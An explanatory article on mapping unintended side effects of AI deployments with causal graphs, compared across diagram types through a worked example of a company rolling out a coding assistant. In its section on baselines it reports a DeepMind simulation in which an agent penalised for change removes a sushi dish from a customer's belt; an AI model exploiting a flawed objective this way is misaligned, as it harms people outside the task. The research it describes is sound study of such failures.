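# Tracing the unintended side effects of AI deployment with causal graphs

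## What side effects and outcome graphs are

A side effect of an AI deployment is a change it causes in an outcome that the deployer did not set out to change. It can be good or bad, and the deployer may or may not have foreseen it. An outcome graph is a diagram for tracing such changes, ideally before they happen. Its points are the deployment decision (the action) and the outcomes, and an arrow from one point to another means that a change in the first would change the second. The action may be a launch, a company-wide rollout, a restriction or a withdrawal.

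People worried about unintended side effects long before AI. Thomas More complained in 1516 that a remedy for one sore provokes another, and the management scholar Sterman (2001) quotes him in *System Dynamics Modeling*. Lawyers, sociologists and AI safety researchers have each worked on parts of the problem since, mostly without reading one another's work.

A software company gives all its developers an AI coding assistant, a program that proposes or writes code on request. The aimed-at outcome is more code. Colleagues read each change before release, a step called code review, but some faults still reach customers. The assistant may change how long code review takes and how many faults reach customers, even though the company didn't buy it to change either.

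### Intention

AI researchers used the term "side effect" for years without settling what it meant. In *Defining and Identifying the Legal Culpability of Side Effects Using Causal Graphs*, Ashton (2022) objected that people who use the term differently may be solving different problems, and that calling a harm a side effect tacitly lowers the responsibility for it. He took his definition from medicine, where a side effect is any reaction secondary to the intended therapeutic effect. The term therefore applies only once someone knows the purpose and, Ashton adds, has mapped the causal mechanisms.

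Ashton starts with the intended outcomes and adds every intermediate outcome that must occur to bring them about. A cook who intends to make an omelette, for example, also intends to break the eggs. Any other outcome that causally depends on the action is a side effect. At the software company, shorter reviews and extra faults are both side effects. If the managers' ultimate aim is earlier releases and they see code as the means to achieve it, code still counts as intended because it is a necessary means. If developers with the assistant end up writing less code than before, the company has failed at its aim. Ashton tentatively calls this an adverse outcome and distinguishes it from a side effect.

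It is often unclear which outcomes someone intended. One test is whether they would act the same way if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If Bob were guaranteed the money without a fire, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed whatever he did, he would still light the fire, so he did not intend to destroy it, although he knew he would. Similarly, the software company would cancel the licences if it were guaranteed the extra code by other means, but not if it were going to get the extra faults anyway, so it intended the extra code but not the faults.

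Real decisions tend to have several motives, and the simple test then fails. A company might want more code and also want to look modern to recruits, when neither reason alone would justify the fee. Ward and colleagues look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed under some other action, would make that action just as good. They count every outcome in the set as intended.

In *All models are wrong*, a lecture on system dynamics (the study of organisations and economies through feedback and simulation), Sterman (2002) rejected the distinction entirely: "There are no side effects—only effects." He argued that people take credit for the effects they expected and liked and call the rest side effects, when the surprise comes from their own flawed understanding of the world. This conflicts less with Ashton than it seems to, because Ashton sorts effects by an actor's purpose, and the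 causal system itself contains no such sorting. In practice, one should therefore draw the arrows first and only then ask which outcomes the deployer intended.

Calling a harm a side effect also does little to excuse it. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, discusses a legal example in which a man bombs his own plane for the insurance and says he never wanted the passengers dead. English law can still treat the deaths as intended if they were virtually certain and he knew it. Ashton then changes the example so that the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of going off. The deaths are now unlikely overall, but they are certain in every case where the man gets his money, so Ashton's definition still counts them as intended. The same reasoning applies to much milder effects. A company that doubts whether its coding assistant will raise output should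 still ask what happens to code review if it does.

### The baseline

An effect of an action is a difference between what happens and what would have happened without the action, which is called the baseline. The state of things before the action is usually the wrong baseline, even though it is the obvious choice.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), a DeepMind paper, describes simulated agents that lose reward for disturbing their surroundings. In one simulation, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish towards a hungry customer. The agent only has to reach a goal square, and it can do so just as fast without touching the dish. But an agent penalised for any irreversible departure from the starting state takes the sushi off the belt, because the starting state can't be restored once the customer has eaten it. The agent would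 otherwise be penalised for a change it did not cause. This behaviour disappeared when the penalty instead compared the world with one in which the agent had done nothing.

A before-and-after count of software faults has the same flaw. If the company was about to replace its payment system anyway, faults would have risen with or without the assistant. Even without the rollout, some developers would probably have paid for an assistant themselves, so the baseline already includes some machine-written code. The rollout's effect is only the difference from that baseline.

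Krakovna and colleagues also found a problem with resetting the baseline at every step. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase breaks several steps later, the comparison world by then also contains a broken vase, so the agent isn't penalized. Managers who compare each month with the one before can miss slow effects in the same way. The fix in the simulation was to run the world forward both with and without the last action and compare the outcomes.

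### Why people do not see them coming

The classic account of unforeseen effects is the sociologist Robert K. Merton's *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), which gives five reasons for them. First, people act in ignorance, partly because finding out takes time and effort that they need elsewhere. Second, they make errors, most typically by assuming that what worked last time will work again. Third, they may want the immediate result so badly that they never consider further consequences, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". Fourth, they may feel bound by basic values to act in a certain way, whatever the consequences. For example, people followed a religious ethic of hard work and thrift, which produced wealth that then weakened the ethic. Fifth, a public prediction can change the situation it concerns. Merton's example was Marx's forecast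 of growing concentration of wealth and misery, which helped spur workers to organise and so slowed the development Marx had predicted.

Merton also warned against assuming that unforeseen effects are undesirable. For example, the coding assistant might turn out to help new hires find their way around old code, and that would be a side effect too.

A graph can partly address some of these problems. It helps most with immediacy of interest, because whoever draws it has to include something other than the intended result. It helps less with ignorance, though a blank next to an arrow shows what nobody has measured. It helps little with values. Merton's fifth reason poses a separate problem, because other people, including rivals, react to a deployment once they hear of it, and a graph that covers only what happens inside the company omits their reactions.

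### A graph of four nodes

The points in an outcome graph, called nodes, are quantities or events that can take more than one value, such as the number of faults reaching customers in a month. An arrow between two nodes is called a link, and in the graphs Ashton uses it means "is a cause of". Many graphs also give links a sign. A plus means that a rise in the first node makes the second higher than it would otherwise have been, and a minus means that a rise in the first makes the second lower.

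A small graph for the software company could have the rollout as its action and three other nodes. Every link below is an assumption for the company to check.

| From | To | Sign | Supposed reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant rollout | New code written | + | Developers finish changes faster |
| New code written | Review time per change | − | The same reviewers face more changes |
| Review time per change | Faults reaching customers | − | Slower reading catches more |
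| Assistant rollout | Faults reaching customers | − | The assistant flags slips while a developer types |
| Faults reaching customers | New code written | − | Developers leave new work to make repairs |

A path is a chain of links followed in the direction of the arrows. One path runs from the rollout through new code and review time to faults, and the nodes in between are called intermediate nodes. A path is positive if it has an even number of negative links and negative if it has an odd number. The path through new code and review time has two negative links, so the rollout raises faults along it. The direct link from the rollout to faults is also a path, and it is negative.

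The last row of the table completes a feedback loop, a path that returns to its starting node. More new code shortens reviews, shorter reviews let more faults through, and repairing those faults takes developers away from new code. This loop has three minuses, so it dampens the first change and reduces the gain the company bought the assistant for. Sterman calls the general pattern policy resistance, the tendency of a system's response to defeat the intervention. Loops can also reinforce a change. If developers rush the repairs and each batch introduces new faults, those faults lead to more rushed repairs and more faults. Some kinds of graph cannot contain loops, which matters when choosing among them.

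Two nodes can also be correlated with no arrow between them if they share a common cause. In the weeks before a big release, for example, the deadline leads developers to write more code and reviewers to hurry. An analyst who saw only that busy weeks have shorter reviews would attribute the whole pattern to the link from code to review time, and so overstate the assistant's effect on reviews.

In such a graph, an action can change only the nodes that some path from it reaches. The rollout does not change the release date, however closely the two coincide. One of the formal procedures that Ashton adapts begins by removing every node that has no decision among its ancestors. Setting a node's value directly also changes the graph. If the company requires half an hour of reading for every change, review time no longer depends on how much code arrives, so the arrow into review time is removed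 and the arrows out of it stay.

The rule is only as reliable as the arrows in the graph. Leaving out an arrow also means claiming that no direct influence exists, and people leave arrows out far more casually than they draw them.

Drawing the boundary of an outcome graph means deciding which actors, outcomes and time span to include, and that decision depends heavily on whose interests the person drawing it has in mind. Securities filings offer an unusually measurable example. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the risk sections that the companies involved had filed with the US securities regulator. In half the cases, the company named that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. The share was 44% for harms arising from the system's own capabilities, 60% for harms arising from wider effects on society,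 and 98% for harms such as disinformation or damage to the news ecosystem. The paper's explanation is that the filings exist to tell investors what could cost them money, and harm to the public at large rarely does.

In *Risk Analysis Technique for the Evaluation of AI Technologies*, Iden, Zwarg and Abdou use a routine to try to widen the range of effects they consider. They search for what each effect they find goes on to cause, and at every stage they ask about the economy, the natural environment, and people the deployer will never meet or even know of. They give no rule for when to stop, and the search has no natural end.

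### What a graph adds to a list of risks

Most organisations list the possible harms of a deployment. The software company's list would include "more faults reach customers", perhaps with a likelihood and a severity. The graph includes the same harm, but also shows the steps that lead to it. The list entry would be the same whether faults rise because reviewers are short of time or because the assistant writes subtly wrong code that no reviewer would catch, but hiring more reviewers should help only in the first case.

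The route also shows where to intervene. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) recommends that regulators set out, for each harm, the causal pathways and the points along them where someone can act, so that they address the cause rather than a visible correlate. In the four-node graph, the company could limit how much code each developer submits, set a minimum reading time, or instead catch faults after release. Each option acts on a different part of the graph and has its own downstream effects. For instance, a minimum reading time will make finished changes queue, and the graph does not yet have a node for the queue.

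A graph also shows where paths conflict. The rollout lowers faults by one path and raises them by another, and both paths end at the same node. A list tends to separate the two effects, putting one under benefits and the other under risks. The graph makes it clear that predicting whether faults will rise or fall overall requires an estimate of each link's strength as well as its sign.

Effects that look harmless individually can also combine to cause harm. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) imagine an employee telling a workplace support chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. One component fetches the employee's recent messages about deadlines, another classifies the case as a crisis, and a passing moment of stress leads to a formal report. Neumann and Singh are writing about chains of components inside an AI product, but the same reasoning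 applies to the effects of a deployment, which can amplify, dampen or cancel one another. Checking each effect alone misses these interactions.

In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) argues that risk lists inherently fail because they assume stable causes and fixed boundaries, while the people affected keep adapting. He proposes that regulators map actors, incentives and feedback loops instead. The paper presents no data, and it probably undervalues lists, which are quick to write and easy to check against experience. A list is also a reasonable starting point for a graph, since each item is a possible node.

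## Choosing the kind of graph

The software company drew its four nodes with plus and minus signs and let the arrows form a loop, but there are other ways to draw the same situation. Managers, engineers and statisticians have developed their own kinds of causal graph, and the same arrow can stand for a hunch in one kind and an equation in another. The kind of graph the company chooses determines how much it must find out to finish the graph and what it can work out from it afterwards.

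### Graphs that start from a decision or a feared event

In 2010 Lorien Pratt and Mark Zangari invented decision intelligence, an approach to business decisions built around the causal decision diagram. In *The Decision Intelligence Handbook* (2023), Malcolm and Pratt put the actions a manager could take (the levers) on the left and the outcomes on the right, and join them by chains of intermediate results. These results follow from the actions and aren't further tasks. External factors, which the manager can't change, also feed into the chains. For the software company, the rollout is a lever, review time is an intermediate result and the release deadline is an external factor.

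An arrow here means the people drawing it believe one thing leads to another. They need no data to map where each action might lead. They can add data and models later to simulate the diagram on a computer.

Users start with the outcomes they want, though, so side effects such as extra faults get no node unless someone thinks to add one. In *Systems Mapping*, a handbook on seven kinds of diagram, Barbrook-Johnson and Penn see a similar weakness in theory of change diagrams, which charities and governments use to set out how a programme should reach its goals. They warn that focusing on intended results can blind people to unintended ones. A simple remedy is to reserve part of the diagram's right-hand side for outcomes that nobody is aiming for.

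The bow-tie diagram, common in safety work, suits this search even less. It puts one feared event at the centre, with causes and preventive controls on one side and consequences and protective controls on the other. In *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026), 35 IBM developers drew bow-ties for AI products that act autonomously, each starting from a risk their team had already tried to mitigate. That made sense for studying controls, but it requires knowing which event to fear. The software company could use a bow-tie once it has identified extra faults as a danger and wants to plan against them.

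### Causal loop diagrams

The company's graph is a small causal loop diagram, though modellers would also label its feedback loop "balancing", meaning that it dampens change. People can draw such a diagram from opinions, interviews or documents. It helps them see which loops might amplify or resist a change, but not how large the effects are.

These diagrams came out of system dynamics, which Jay Forrester developed in the 1950s, using simulations, to study why businesses succeed or fail. According to Barbrook-Johnson and Penn, modellers began using loop diagrams later, mainly to explain finished models to other people, and the diagrams became a method of their own only after that. The best-known example is a map of the causes of obesity that the British government published in 2007. It was very influential, and people still cite it as a "horrendogram", a picture so tangled that the problem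 looks hopeless.

An arrow that could take either sign usually combines two paths with opposite effects. The Systems Thinker's *Fine-Tuning Your Causal Loop Diagrams* gives the example of price and revenue. A higher price brings in more per sale but usually reduces the number of sales, so the diagram needs a separate path for each effect.

### Stocks and flows

A stock-and-flow model is the simulation that system dynamics started from. A stock is something that accumulates or drains, such as the faults in released software that nobody has repaired yet. A flow is the rate at which a stock changes. New faults flow in and repairs flow out:

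change in open faults per month = new faults per month − repairs per month

Each flow needs an equation, and each stock needs a starting value. The computer then calculates the stocks step by step, so the company can see how open faults would develop over two years under different review policies. A stock-and-flow diagram represents delay and accumulation more directly than the other graphs in this section.

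Barbrook-Johnson and Penn describe a model of tourism in the Maldives by Kapmeier and Gonçalves. When the simulated government made the islands easier to reach or added capacity, tourist numbers rose and then crashed, because the extra visitors caused pollution that made the islands less attractive. Lower prices had a smaller effect and produced no crash. The equations require a lot of judgement. For example, "attractiveness" has no natural unit, so the modellers multiplied the effects of crowding, bed shortages, pollution and price, and bounded each with an S-shaped curve. Choosing a different curve could change the simulated crash. Models of this kind also take longer to build than any other in the handbook, and they work best on one problem that changes over time rather than on a whole organisation.

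Stocks also expose a flaw in the usual reading of loop diagrams, which Richardson (1986) pointed out in *Problems with causal‐loop diagrams*. Many guides, including Barbrook-Johnson and Penn's, say that a plus means two nodes rise or fall together. Suppose 60 new faults reach customers each month and developers repair 40, so open faults grow by 20 a month. Better reviews then cut the new faults to 50. Open faults still grow, by 10 a month, although the arrow from new faults to open faults carries a plus. The company's graph avoids this flaw because a plus there means only that a rise or fall in the first node leaves the second higher or lower than it would otherwise have been. Without the cut to 50, there would be even more open faults.

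### Whether a diagram without numbers can predict behaviour

Richardson's criticism is part of a longer debate about whether to infer a system's behaviour from an unquantified diagram. Jack Homer, who took part, recounts the debate in the System Dynamics Society's *Models, Maps, and Levels of Evidence*. In the early 1980s, Eric Wolstenholme and others claimed that one might infer from a qualitative map how a system changes over time. Peter Senge's *The Fifth Discipline* (1990) then popularised "system archetypes", a set of recurring loop patterns, and some readers concluded that they could recognise a pattern and go straight to the solution without simulation.

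Coyle (1999), in *Qualitative Modelling in System Dynamics*, questioned the field's traditional view that only a fully quantified model can support policy advice, and discussed the problems of quantification. In a 2000 article, he asked whether some situations are so uncertain that a quantified model adds nothing to the diagram. Homer and Oliva (2001), in *Maps and models in system dynamics*, replied that simulation nearly always adds value. Coyle (2001), in *Rejoinder to Homer and Oliva*, answered that the two sides agreed on a good deal and differed mainly over how much quantification adds to a diagram. In 2024, Clancy and Zaini still found significant tensions over whether loop diagrams count as system dynamics at all.

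The software company's graph suggests that both sides are partly right. Suppose the assistant catches 10 faults a month as developers type. The rollout reduces faults if shorter reviews let 6 more through, but increases faults if shorter reviews let 14 more through. The signed diagram is the same in both cases. It would show the direction of the total effect only if every path to faults had the same sign and no loop complicated the result.

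Coyle's worry applies as soon as someone supplies the numbers. If nobody has measured how reviewers behave under pressure, a simulation's prediction of 4 extra faults a month is only a guess, however precise it looks. But the company can still try a range of plausible guesses. If faults rise under all of them, it has learned something the diagram couldn't show, and if they rise under only some, it knows which link to measure first. This use of simulation seems to me too modest for anyone to object to, and it takes little work in a graph of four nodes. In a model with dozens of soft quantities it can take months, and Coyle's question becomes much harder to dismiss.

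### Fuzzy cognitive maps

A fuzzy cognitive map is a compromise between a signed diagram and a simulation. Each arrow has a weight between −1 and 1, which people usually estimate in a workshop. A computer passes a change along the arrows repeatedly until the values settle or start to cycle, although in some maps they keep moving in one direction. Bart Kosko introduced the method in 1986, building on the cognitive maps of the 1970s, in which a link was either present or absent.

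The map can rank outcomes by how strongly an action affects them. It can also compare policies. In 2009, Kasper Kok used a map of deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon to look at limits on exports and on infrastructure. The numbers have no units, so a value of 0.4 for faults doesn't mean 40% more faults.

Barbrook-Johnson and Penn warn that users give the weights two incompatible meanings. In Kosko's original version, a weight records how certain people are that one thing causes another. In the version that participants in most workshops find natural, it records how strong the effect is. One reviewer might write 0.3 because she doubts that more code shortens reviews, while a colleague writes 0.3 because he is sure that it does, but only slightly. Combining their answers gives a number with no clear meaning, so the company should tell everyone beforehand that a weight means strength.

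The certainty version also needs a mathematical function to keep the values within bounds. Barbrook-Johnson and Penn report that the choice of function can matter more than the map, and can even reverse the results.

The steps also don't correspond to time, although a plot of them looks like a forecast. An effect that takes a day and one that takes three years both happen in one step. Shorter reviews might let faults through the same week, while the loss of junior developers' skills could take years to show. A map with both links wouldn't show which effect comes first.

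### Bayesian networks and influence diagrams

In a Bayesian network, each node has a set of possible states, such as short and long for review time. An arrow means that the probabilities of one node's states depend on the state of another. The computer scientist Judea Pearl named these networks in the 1980s, when researchers were looking for ways to make expert systems reason under uncertainty. Each node needs a table of probabilities, which can come from data or from experts.

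The tables can also account for causes that the graph leaves out, which a signed arrow can't do. In an invented example from Barbrook-Johnson and Penn, an outcome has a 90% chance of happening when two interventions are both in place and a 20% chance when neither is. The 10% chance that it doesn't happen with both, and the 20% chance that it happens with neither, represent the effect of everything else going on.

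The company can use the network in both directions. It can enter the rollout and read off the probability of a bad month for faults, or enter a bad month and see how likely it is that reviews were short. However, the number of probabilities to fill in grows quickly as a node gains parents (nodes with arrows into it). A node with three parents that have three states each needs a row of probabilities for each of 27 combinations, and experts soon tire of filling them in. The network also can't contain loops, so a modeller has to repeat nodes for successive periods to show, for example, faults in one quarter affecting new code in the next.

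An influence diagram adds decisions and values to a Bayesian network. Ronald Howard and James Matheson set out this form in the early 1980s. Some writers use the same name for loop diagrams or for plain Bayesian networks. An arrow into a decision node shows what the decision maker knows when choosing, and a value node holds a score for each combination of results. Analysts can then calculate which option has the highest expected value, but the calculation counts only the results that the value node scores. If the company scores new code and licence fees but leaves out faults, the diagram may give a correct probability of extra faults and still rank the rollout as the best option, because the faults don't lower its score.

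### Setting a variable and observing it

The arrows in a Bayesian network don't have to be causal. A two-node network with an arrow from review time to faults can fit the company's records equally well with the arrow reversed. The direction of the arrow doesn't matter for prediction, but it does matter for a decision, because the company wants to know what will happen if it changes something.

Pearl developed structural causal models in the 1990s, drawing partly on older work in statistics and economics. Such a model gives each node an equation containing the node's direct causes and a term for everything unmeasured. An arrow from one node to another means that the first appears in the second's equation. To represent an intervention that sets a node to a chosen value, the analyst replaces that node's equation with the value and leaves the other equations alone. Pearl writes this as do(X =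 x), and the notation is called the do-operator.

Suppose the company's changes to its code come in two types, with these invented figures:

| Type of change | Share of all changes | Share that get a long review | Faulty after a short review | Faulty after a long review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 50% | 20% | 4% | 2% |
| Complex | 50% | 80% | 20% | 12% |

Long reviews reduce faults in both types of change. But complex changes get longer reviews and also contain more faults, so complexity is a common cause of review length and faults. As a result, 10% of the changes with long reviews in the company's records turn out faulty, against 7.2% of those with short ones. An analyst who overlooked complexity might wrongly conclude that long reviews do harm.

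If the company instead required a long review for every change, complexity would no longer affect review time. Half the changes would be complex, and 7% would be faulty. With short reviews for every change, the figure would be 12%. The two calculations differ only in how they weight the types:

P(fault | long) = sum over types of P(fault | long, type) × P(type | long)

P(fault | do(long)) = sum over types of P(fault | long, type) × P(type)

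The top line describes the changes that happened to get long reviews, and the bottom line describes a rule that gives every change a long review. The calculation works only if the company has recorded complexity and there is no other common cause. The do-operator makes the question precise, but the answer can still be wrong if the graph is missing an arrow.

A Bayesian network with causal arrows can do this calculation too. The equations of a structural causal model also let us ask about a single case, such as whether last Tuesday's fault would have reached the customer if the reviewer had taken another twenty minutes.

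Most structural causal models exclude loops, because effects are much harder to define and calculate when two nodes determine each other. *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness* (Lam, 2025) therefore uses both kinds of graph for the same problem. A loop-free causal graph shows the routes by which a person's race or gender could affect a decision, and a system dynamics model shows how decisions feed back into later data and might sustain gaps between groups. The software company could similarly use a structural causal model to estimate the effect of review time on faults, then put the result into a stock-and-flow model that includes the repair loop.

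### Which graph to use

The table below compares the graphs in their ordinary forms. Specialists have extended most of them.

| Graph | Are loops allowed? | Are numbers needed? | Is time represented? | Can other actors choose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decision diagram | Awkward, since it runs from left to right | No, but users can add them | Only as a rough order | No, they are external factors |
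| Causal loop diagram | Yes | No | Only as marks for delays | No, their reactions are fixed arrows |
| Stock-and-flow model | Yes | Yes, an equation for each flow | Yes | Only by rules written in advance |
| Fuzzy cognitive map | Yes | Rough weights | No, steps are not time | No, their reactions are fixed weights |
| Bayesian network | No | Yes, probabilities | Only with repeated nodes | No, their behaviour is a probability |
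| Influence diagram | No | Yes, probabilities and values | As the order of decisions | One decision maker, or several in extended versions |
| Structural causal model | Usually not | Not to draw it, but yes to size an effect | Only with repeated nodes | No, their behaviour is an equation |

Barbrook-Johnson and Penn observe that people often pick a method because they already know it or because a client asked for it. The question and the time available are a better starting point.

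A causal loop diagram is the best choice for a half-day workshop, because people can learn the rules in minutes and the diagram includes loops, which are easy to overlook, from the start. It helps to borrow the layout of the causal decision diagram, with the action on the left and all outcomes, including unwanted ones, on the right. If time remains, participants can rate the arrows as weak, medium or strong, which begins to turn the diagram into a fuzzy cognitive map. The company can reuse most of this work if it later needs probabilities. Barbrook-Johnson and Penn recommend drawing an unrestricted map with participants first and cutting it down to a Bayesian network afterwards.

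When data are available for a decision, a structural causal model of the few links that matter most is a good starting point, because records of what happened can mislead people about what a new policy would do. The software company can start with this model because it has review times and fault counts. If experts have to fill large gaps in the data, a Bayesian network with causal arrows makes their guesses explicit, and an influence diagram can compare several options. If the company is mainly concerned about something that builds up over months, such as a backlog of repairs, it needs a stock-and-flow model.

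The right graph for a market with few rivals is an influence diagram with a separate decision node for each rival. If the assistant lets the company cut its prices, and two large competitors sell similar software, each firm will base its decision partly on what it expects the others to do. An arrow from the company's price to a competitor's price would fix the competitor's reaction in advance, even if the company later changed its plans in a way that gave the competitor reason to react differently. With hundreds of small rivals, a single arrow may be good enough, since none of them is likely to plan around this one company.

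## Drawing the graph: outcomes, links and boundary

The software company has booked half a day and chosen a causal loop diagram, with the action on the left and the outcomes on the right. It now needs a procedure for drawing it, and the one below combines two workshop methods. Lorien Pratt's method for causal decision diagrams starts from a decision and takes a half or full day. The Uncertainty Project's *Causal Decision Diagrams (CDD)* breaks it into nine steps. Participatory systems mapping starts from what people care about. People who know a system, or live with its effects, draw it together over several sessions and often end up with 50 or 100 nodes and several times as many links. Pratt's steps keep a group moving, while systems mapping is better at finding outcomes that nobody intended.

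### State the action

Pratt's workshop opens with a simple statement of the decision, including any constraints from the executive who sponsors it. The company writes, "From March, every developer gets a licence and may use the assistant on all code." "Adopt AI" would be too vague to trace, because an assistant that developers may use only for writing tests has different effects from one they use everywhere. Under its statement, the company writes the baseline, that some developers would otherwise keep paying for an assistant themselves.

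A withdrawal needs its own statement and usually its own graph. If the company cancelled the licences after two years, it wouldn't return to where it started, because developers would have changed how they work and the assistant would have written much of the code.

The choice of participants largely determines which effects come up. Organisers of participatory systems mapping look for people who know the system day to day, people with an overview, and groups that others tend to overlook. They sometimes add a provocateur to challenge the accepted account. The company invites a developer, a code reviewer, a manager, someone from customer support and an engineer who opposed the purchase.

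### List the outcomes

The group begins with what the company wants to achieve, which the manager says is more code. Following Pratt's method, the group then asks why, and she answers that more code should mean more features released. She could go on to say that features keep customers and that customers keep the company alive, so the method stops the chain at the limit of the team's authority. Here the engineering department decides on features and the sales department looks after customers. The intended outcomes are therefore code changes and features released.

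But an action can affect things outside the authority of whoever took it. Customers may leave because of something engineering did, so customer losses also go on the graph as a possible side effect.

In participatory systems mapping, participants put outcomes on the board first and policies last, because people who start from a policy tend to draw the familiar straight line from it to its intended result. The company can get the same benefit by writing the rollout at the left edge and drawing no arrows from it until the outcomes are on the board. The organiser also asks what people who aren't in the room would care about, which here means customers and recent hires.

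Each outcome has to be something that can rise or fall. For example, "quality" becomes the number of software defects that reach customers each month, and "review" becomes the number of changes waiting for a reviewer.

After the group runs out of ideas, it can go through a published list. Reading one before the discussion would probably narrow what people think of. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) compiled a catalogue for general-purpose AI that safety engineers can use as a checklist. Its sections include privacy, bias, finance and the environment. They warn that it is not exhaustive. It's also written mainly for companies that build or sell AI systems, so a software company won't learn much from it about its own review queue.

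### Outcomes that a performance measure leaves out

Groups can overlook an outcome even when they have good data, because the data measure something else. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, discuss decisions that turn out badly because someone used an AI system, but that the same person would have made correctly without it. People may blame the deployer heavily for these decisions, even if the system improves decisions overall.

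Their opening example is Cruise, General Motors' self-driving taxi business. In September 2023 a report found that Cruise's cars in San Francisco caused 94% fewer accidents than comparable human-driven taxis. About a week later, a human driver hit a pedestrian and pushed her into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. A human driver would not have done that. California withdrew Cruise's licence, GM took the cars off the road everywhere, and about a year later GM gave up the business. Lehner and Yeo attribute the withdrawal to this one accident. That is probably too simple, since the regulator also accused Cruise of withholding video of the dragging.

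They then work through an example, with illustrative numbers, of a clinic that uses AI to help read scans for cancer. Out of 1,000 patients, 200 have cancer. Clinicians find 145 of these cancers without the AI and 160 with it, and they also raise fewer false alarms when they use it. If the clinic counts only the value of correct and incorrect diagnoses, its average score per patient rises from 0.18 to 0.40 with the AI.

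Lehner and Yeo next add the credit or blame that follows when someone finds out that the AI changed a diagnosis:

| What the AI changed | Patients per 1,000 | Chance that someone finds out | Value to the clinic if so | Effect on the average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician finds a cancer she would have missed | 25 | 1% | +5 | +0.00125 |
| Clinician misses a cancer she would have found | 10 | 80% | −30 | −0.24 |
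| Clinician raises a false alarm | 70 | 10% | −2 | −0.014 |
| Clinician avoids a false alarm | 90 | 1% | +5 | +0.0045 |

The last column is the product of the three before it, with patients as a share of the total. The four effects add up to about −0.25, which lowers the score from 0.40 to 0.15. The clinic scores 0.18 without the AI, so it does worse with the AI even though patients do better. This is almost entirely because of 10 patients in every 1,000. A missed cancer leads to a formal review in which someone has to explain the error, but nobody reviews correct diagnoses to assign credit.

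If the penalty for a missed cancer were 26 instead of 30, this result would reverse and the clinic would do slightly better with the AI. The example shows that a better-performing system can be a bad choice for the deployer, but not how often that happens. It also suggests asking, for every outcome on the list, who will notice it and whom they will hold responsible. At the software company, a reviewer who approves a defective change written by the assistant might face the same question as the clinician.

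### Work forward and backward

After listing the outcomes, the group starts at the rollout and asks what it changes directly. Developers finish code changes sooner, and the assistant catches some mistakes as they type. The group then asks what a higher number of code changes would lead to, and the manager says more features. Many groups would stop there, because these are the benefits that persuaded them to adopt the assistant.

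Next the group starts from each outcome and asks what would make it rise or fall. The support worker says customers leave after serious defects or after waiting too long for a feature. The reviewer says defects get through when her queue is long and she has to hurry. Someone notices that more code changes would lengthen the queue. This link joins the forward chain to the backward one, creating a path that neither would have produced alone.

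Pratt advises covering whole chains from left to right before going into detail anywhere. Otherwise a group can spend an hour on how developers write requests to the assistant and never reach the customers. When an arrow seems vague, the most useful thing an organiser can do is ask the person who drew it to explain it further, because an apparent single link often turns out to be several.

### Write a mechanism and its evidence for every link

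Each link gets one sentence explaining how the first node changes the second, and a note on the reason for believing it. The sentence should describe what someone does. For example, a reviewer can confirm or deny that "reviewers with a long queue read faster", while "a long queue harms quality" only restates the arrow.

The company ends up with six nodes and eight links. The evidence is invented, like the rest of the example:

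| From | To | Sign | Mechanism | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant rollout | Code changes | + | Developers finish each change sooner | Developers' impressions |
| Assistant rollout | Defects | − (slight) | The assistant flags some slips as developers type | The seller's claims |
| Code changes | Review queue | + | The same reviewers have more to read | Queue records from busy months |
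| Code changes | Features released | + | Developers build each feature out of many changes | Release records |
| Review queue | Defects | + | Reviewers with a long queue read faster | The reviewer's account |
| Review queue | Code changes | − | Developers wait for comments before starting new work | The developer's account |
| Defects | Customer losses | + | Customers cancel after a fault disrupts their work | Reasons given on cancellation forms |
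| Features released | Customer losses | − | Customers who get what they asked for stay | Nobody has checked |

As the last column shows, the company has records for only three of the eight links. Three others rest on what somebody in the room believes, and one on the seller's claims. There is no evidence for the link from features to customer losses, which much of the case for the assistant depends on. The table doesn't yet show how strong the links are, apart from marking one as slight.

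People often take a plus sign to mean that something is good, so they hesitate to put one on the arrow from the queue to defects. It's worth spending ten minutes at the start explaining the signs. When participants disagree about a sign, the organiser should mark the link as uncertain and write down both explanations. A vote wouldn't show which explanation is right, and the two may describe separate paths.

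Three paths now lead from the rollout to customer losses. The rollout lowers losses by preventing slips and by speeding up features, but it raises them by lengthening the review queue. The company had discussed the effect on features at length before buying the assistant, but it found the path through the queue only because someone asked a reviewer.

### Mark the loops

The group should then check whether each node affects anything to its left. The developer says he rarely starts a new change while three others are waiting for comments, so the group draws an arrow from the queue back to code changes. More changes lengthen the queue, and a longer queue slows further changes, so the loop is balancing. If the loop is strong, developers will write less extra code than they would if reviews kept pace.

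People seldom draw such loops without prompting. Axelrod's *Structure of Decision* (1976) collected five studies that used cognitive maps (diagrams of a decision maker's stated causal beliefs) in five policy areas. Sterman's *Learning in and about complex systems* (1994) reports that Axelrod found virtually no feedback in the maps of political leaders. The leaders tended to reason from possible actions to their probable consequences, as in a decision tree, with no links leading back from the consequences.

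Some maps do contain loops, including those of how South Korean and Malaysian policy makers saw their countries' 1997 economic crises. A map of stated beliefs may also contain fewer loops than the politician knows about, because a politician arguing for a policy has little reason to mention that its effects might undo it. Whether workshop participants overlook loops or just don't mention them, the remedy is to ask about loops explicitly.

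### Set the boundary

System dynamics modellers record their boundary in a chart with three lists, as Sterman describes: the variables that the model explains, those that it takes as given, and those that it excludes. The third list takes the most effort, because people have to write down things they have decided not to think about. The company's chart covers one year:

- **Explained:** code changes, review queue, features released, defects and customer losses.
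- **Taken as given:** the number of reviewers, the release calendar and the terms of customers' contracts.
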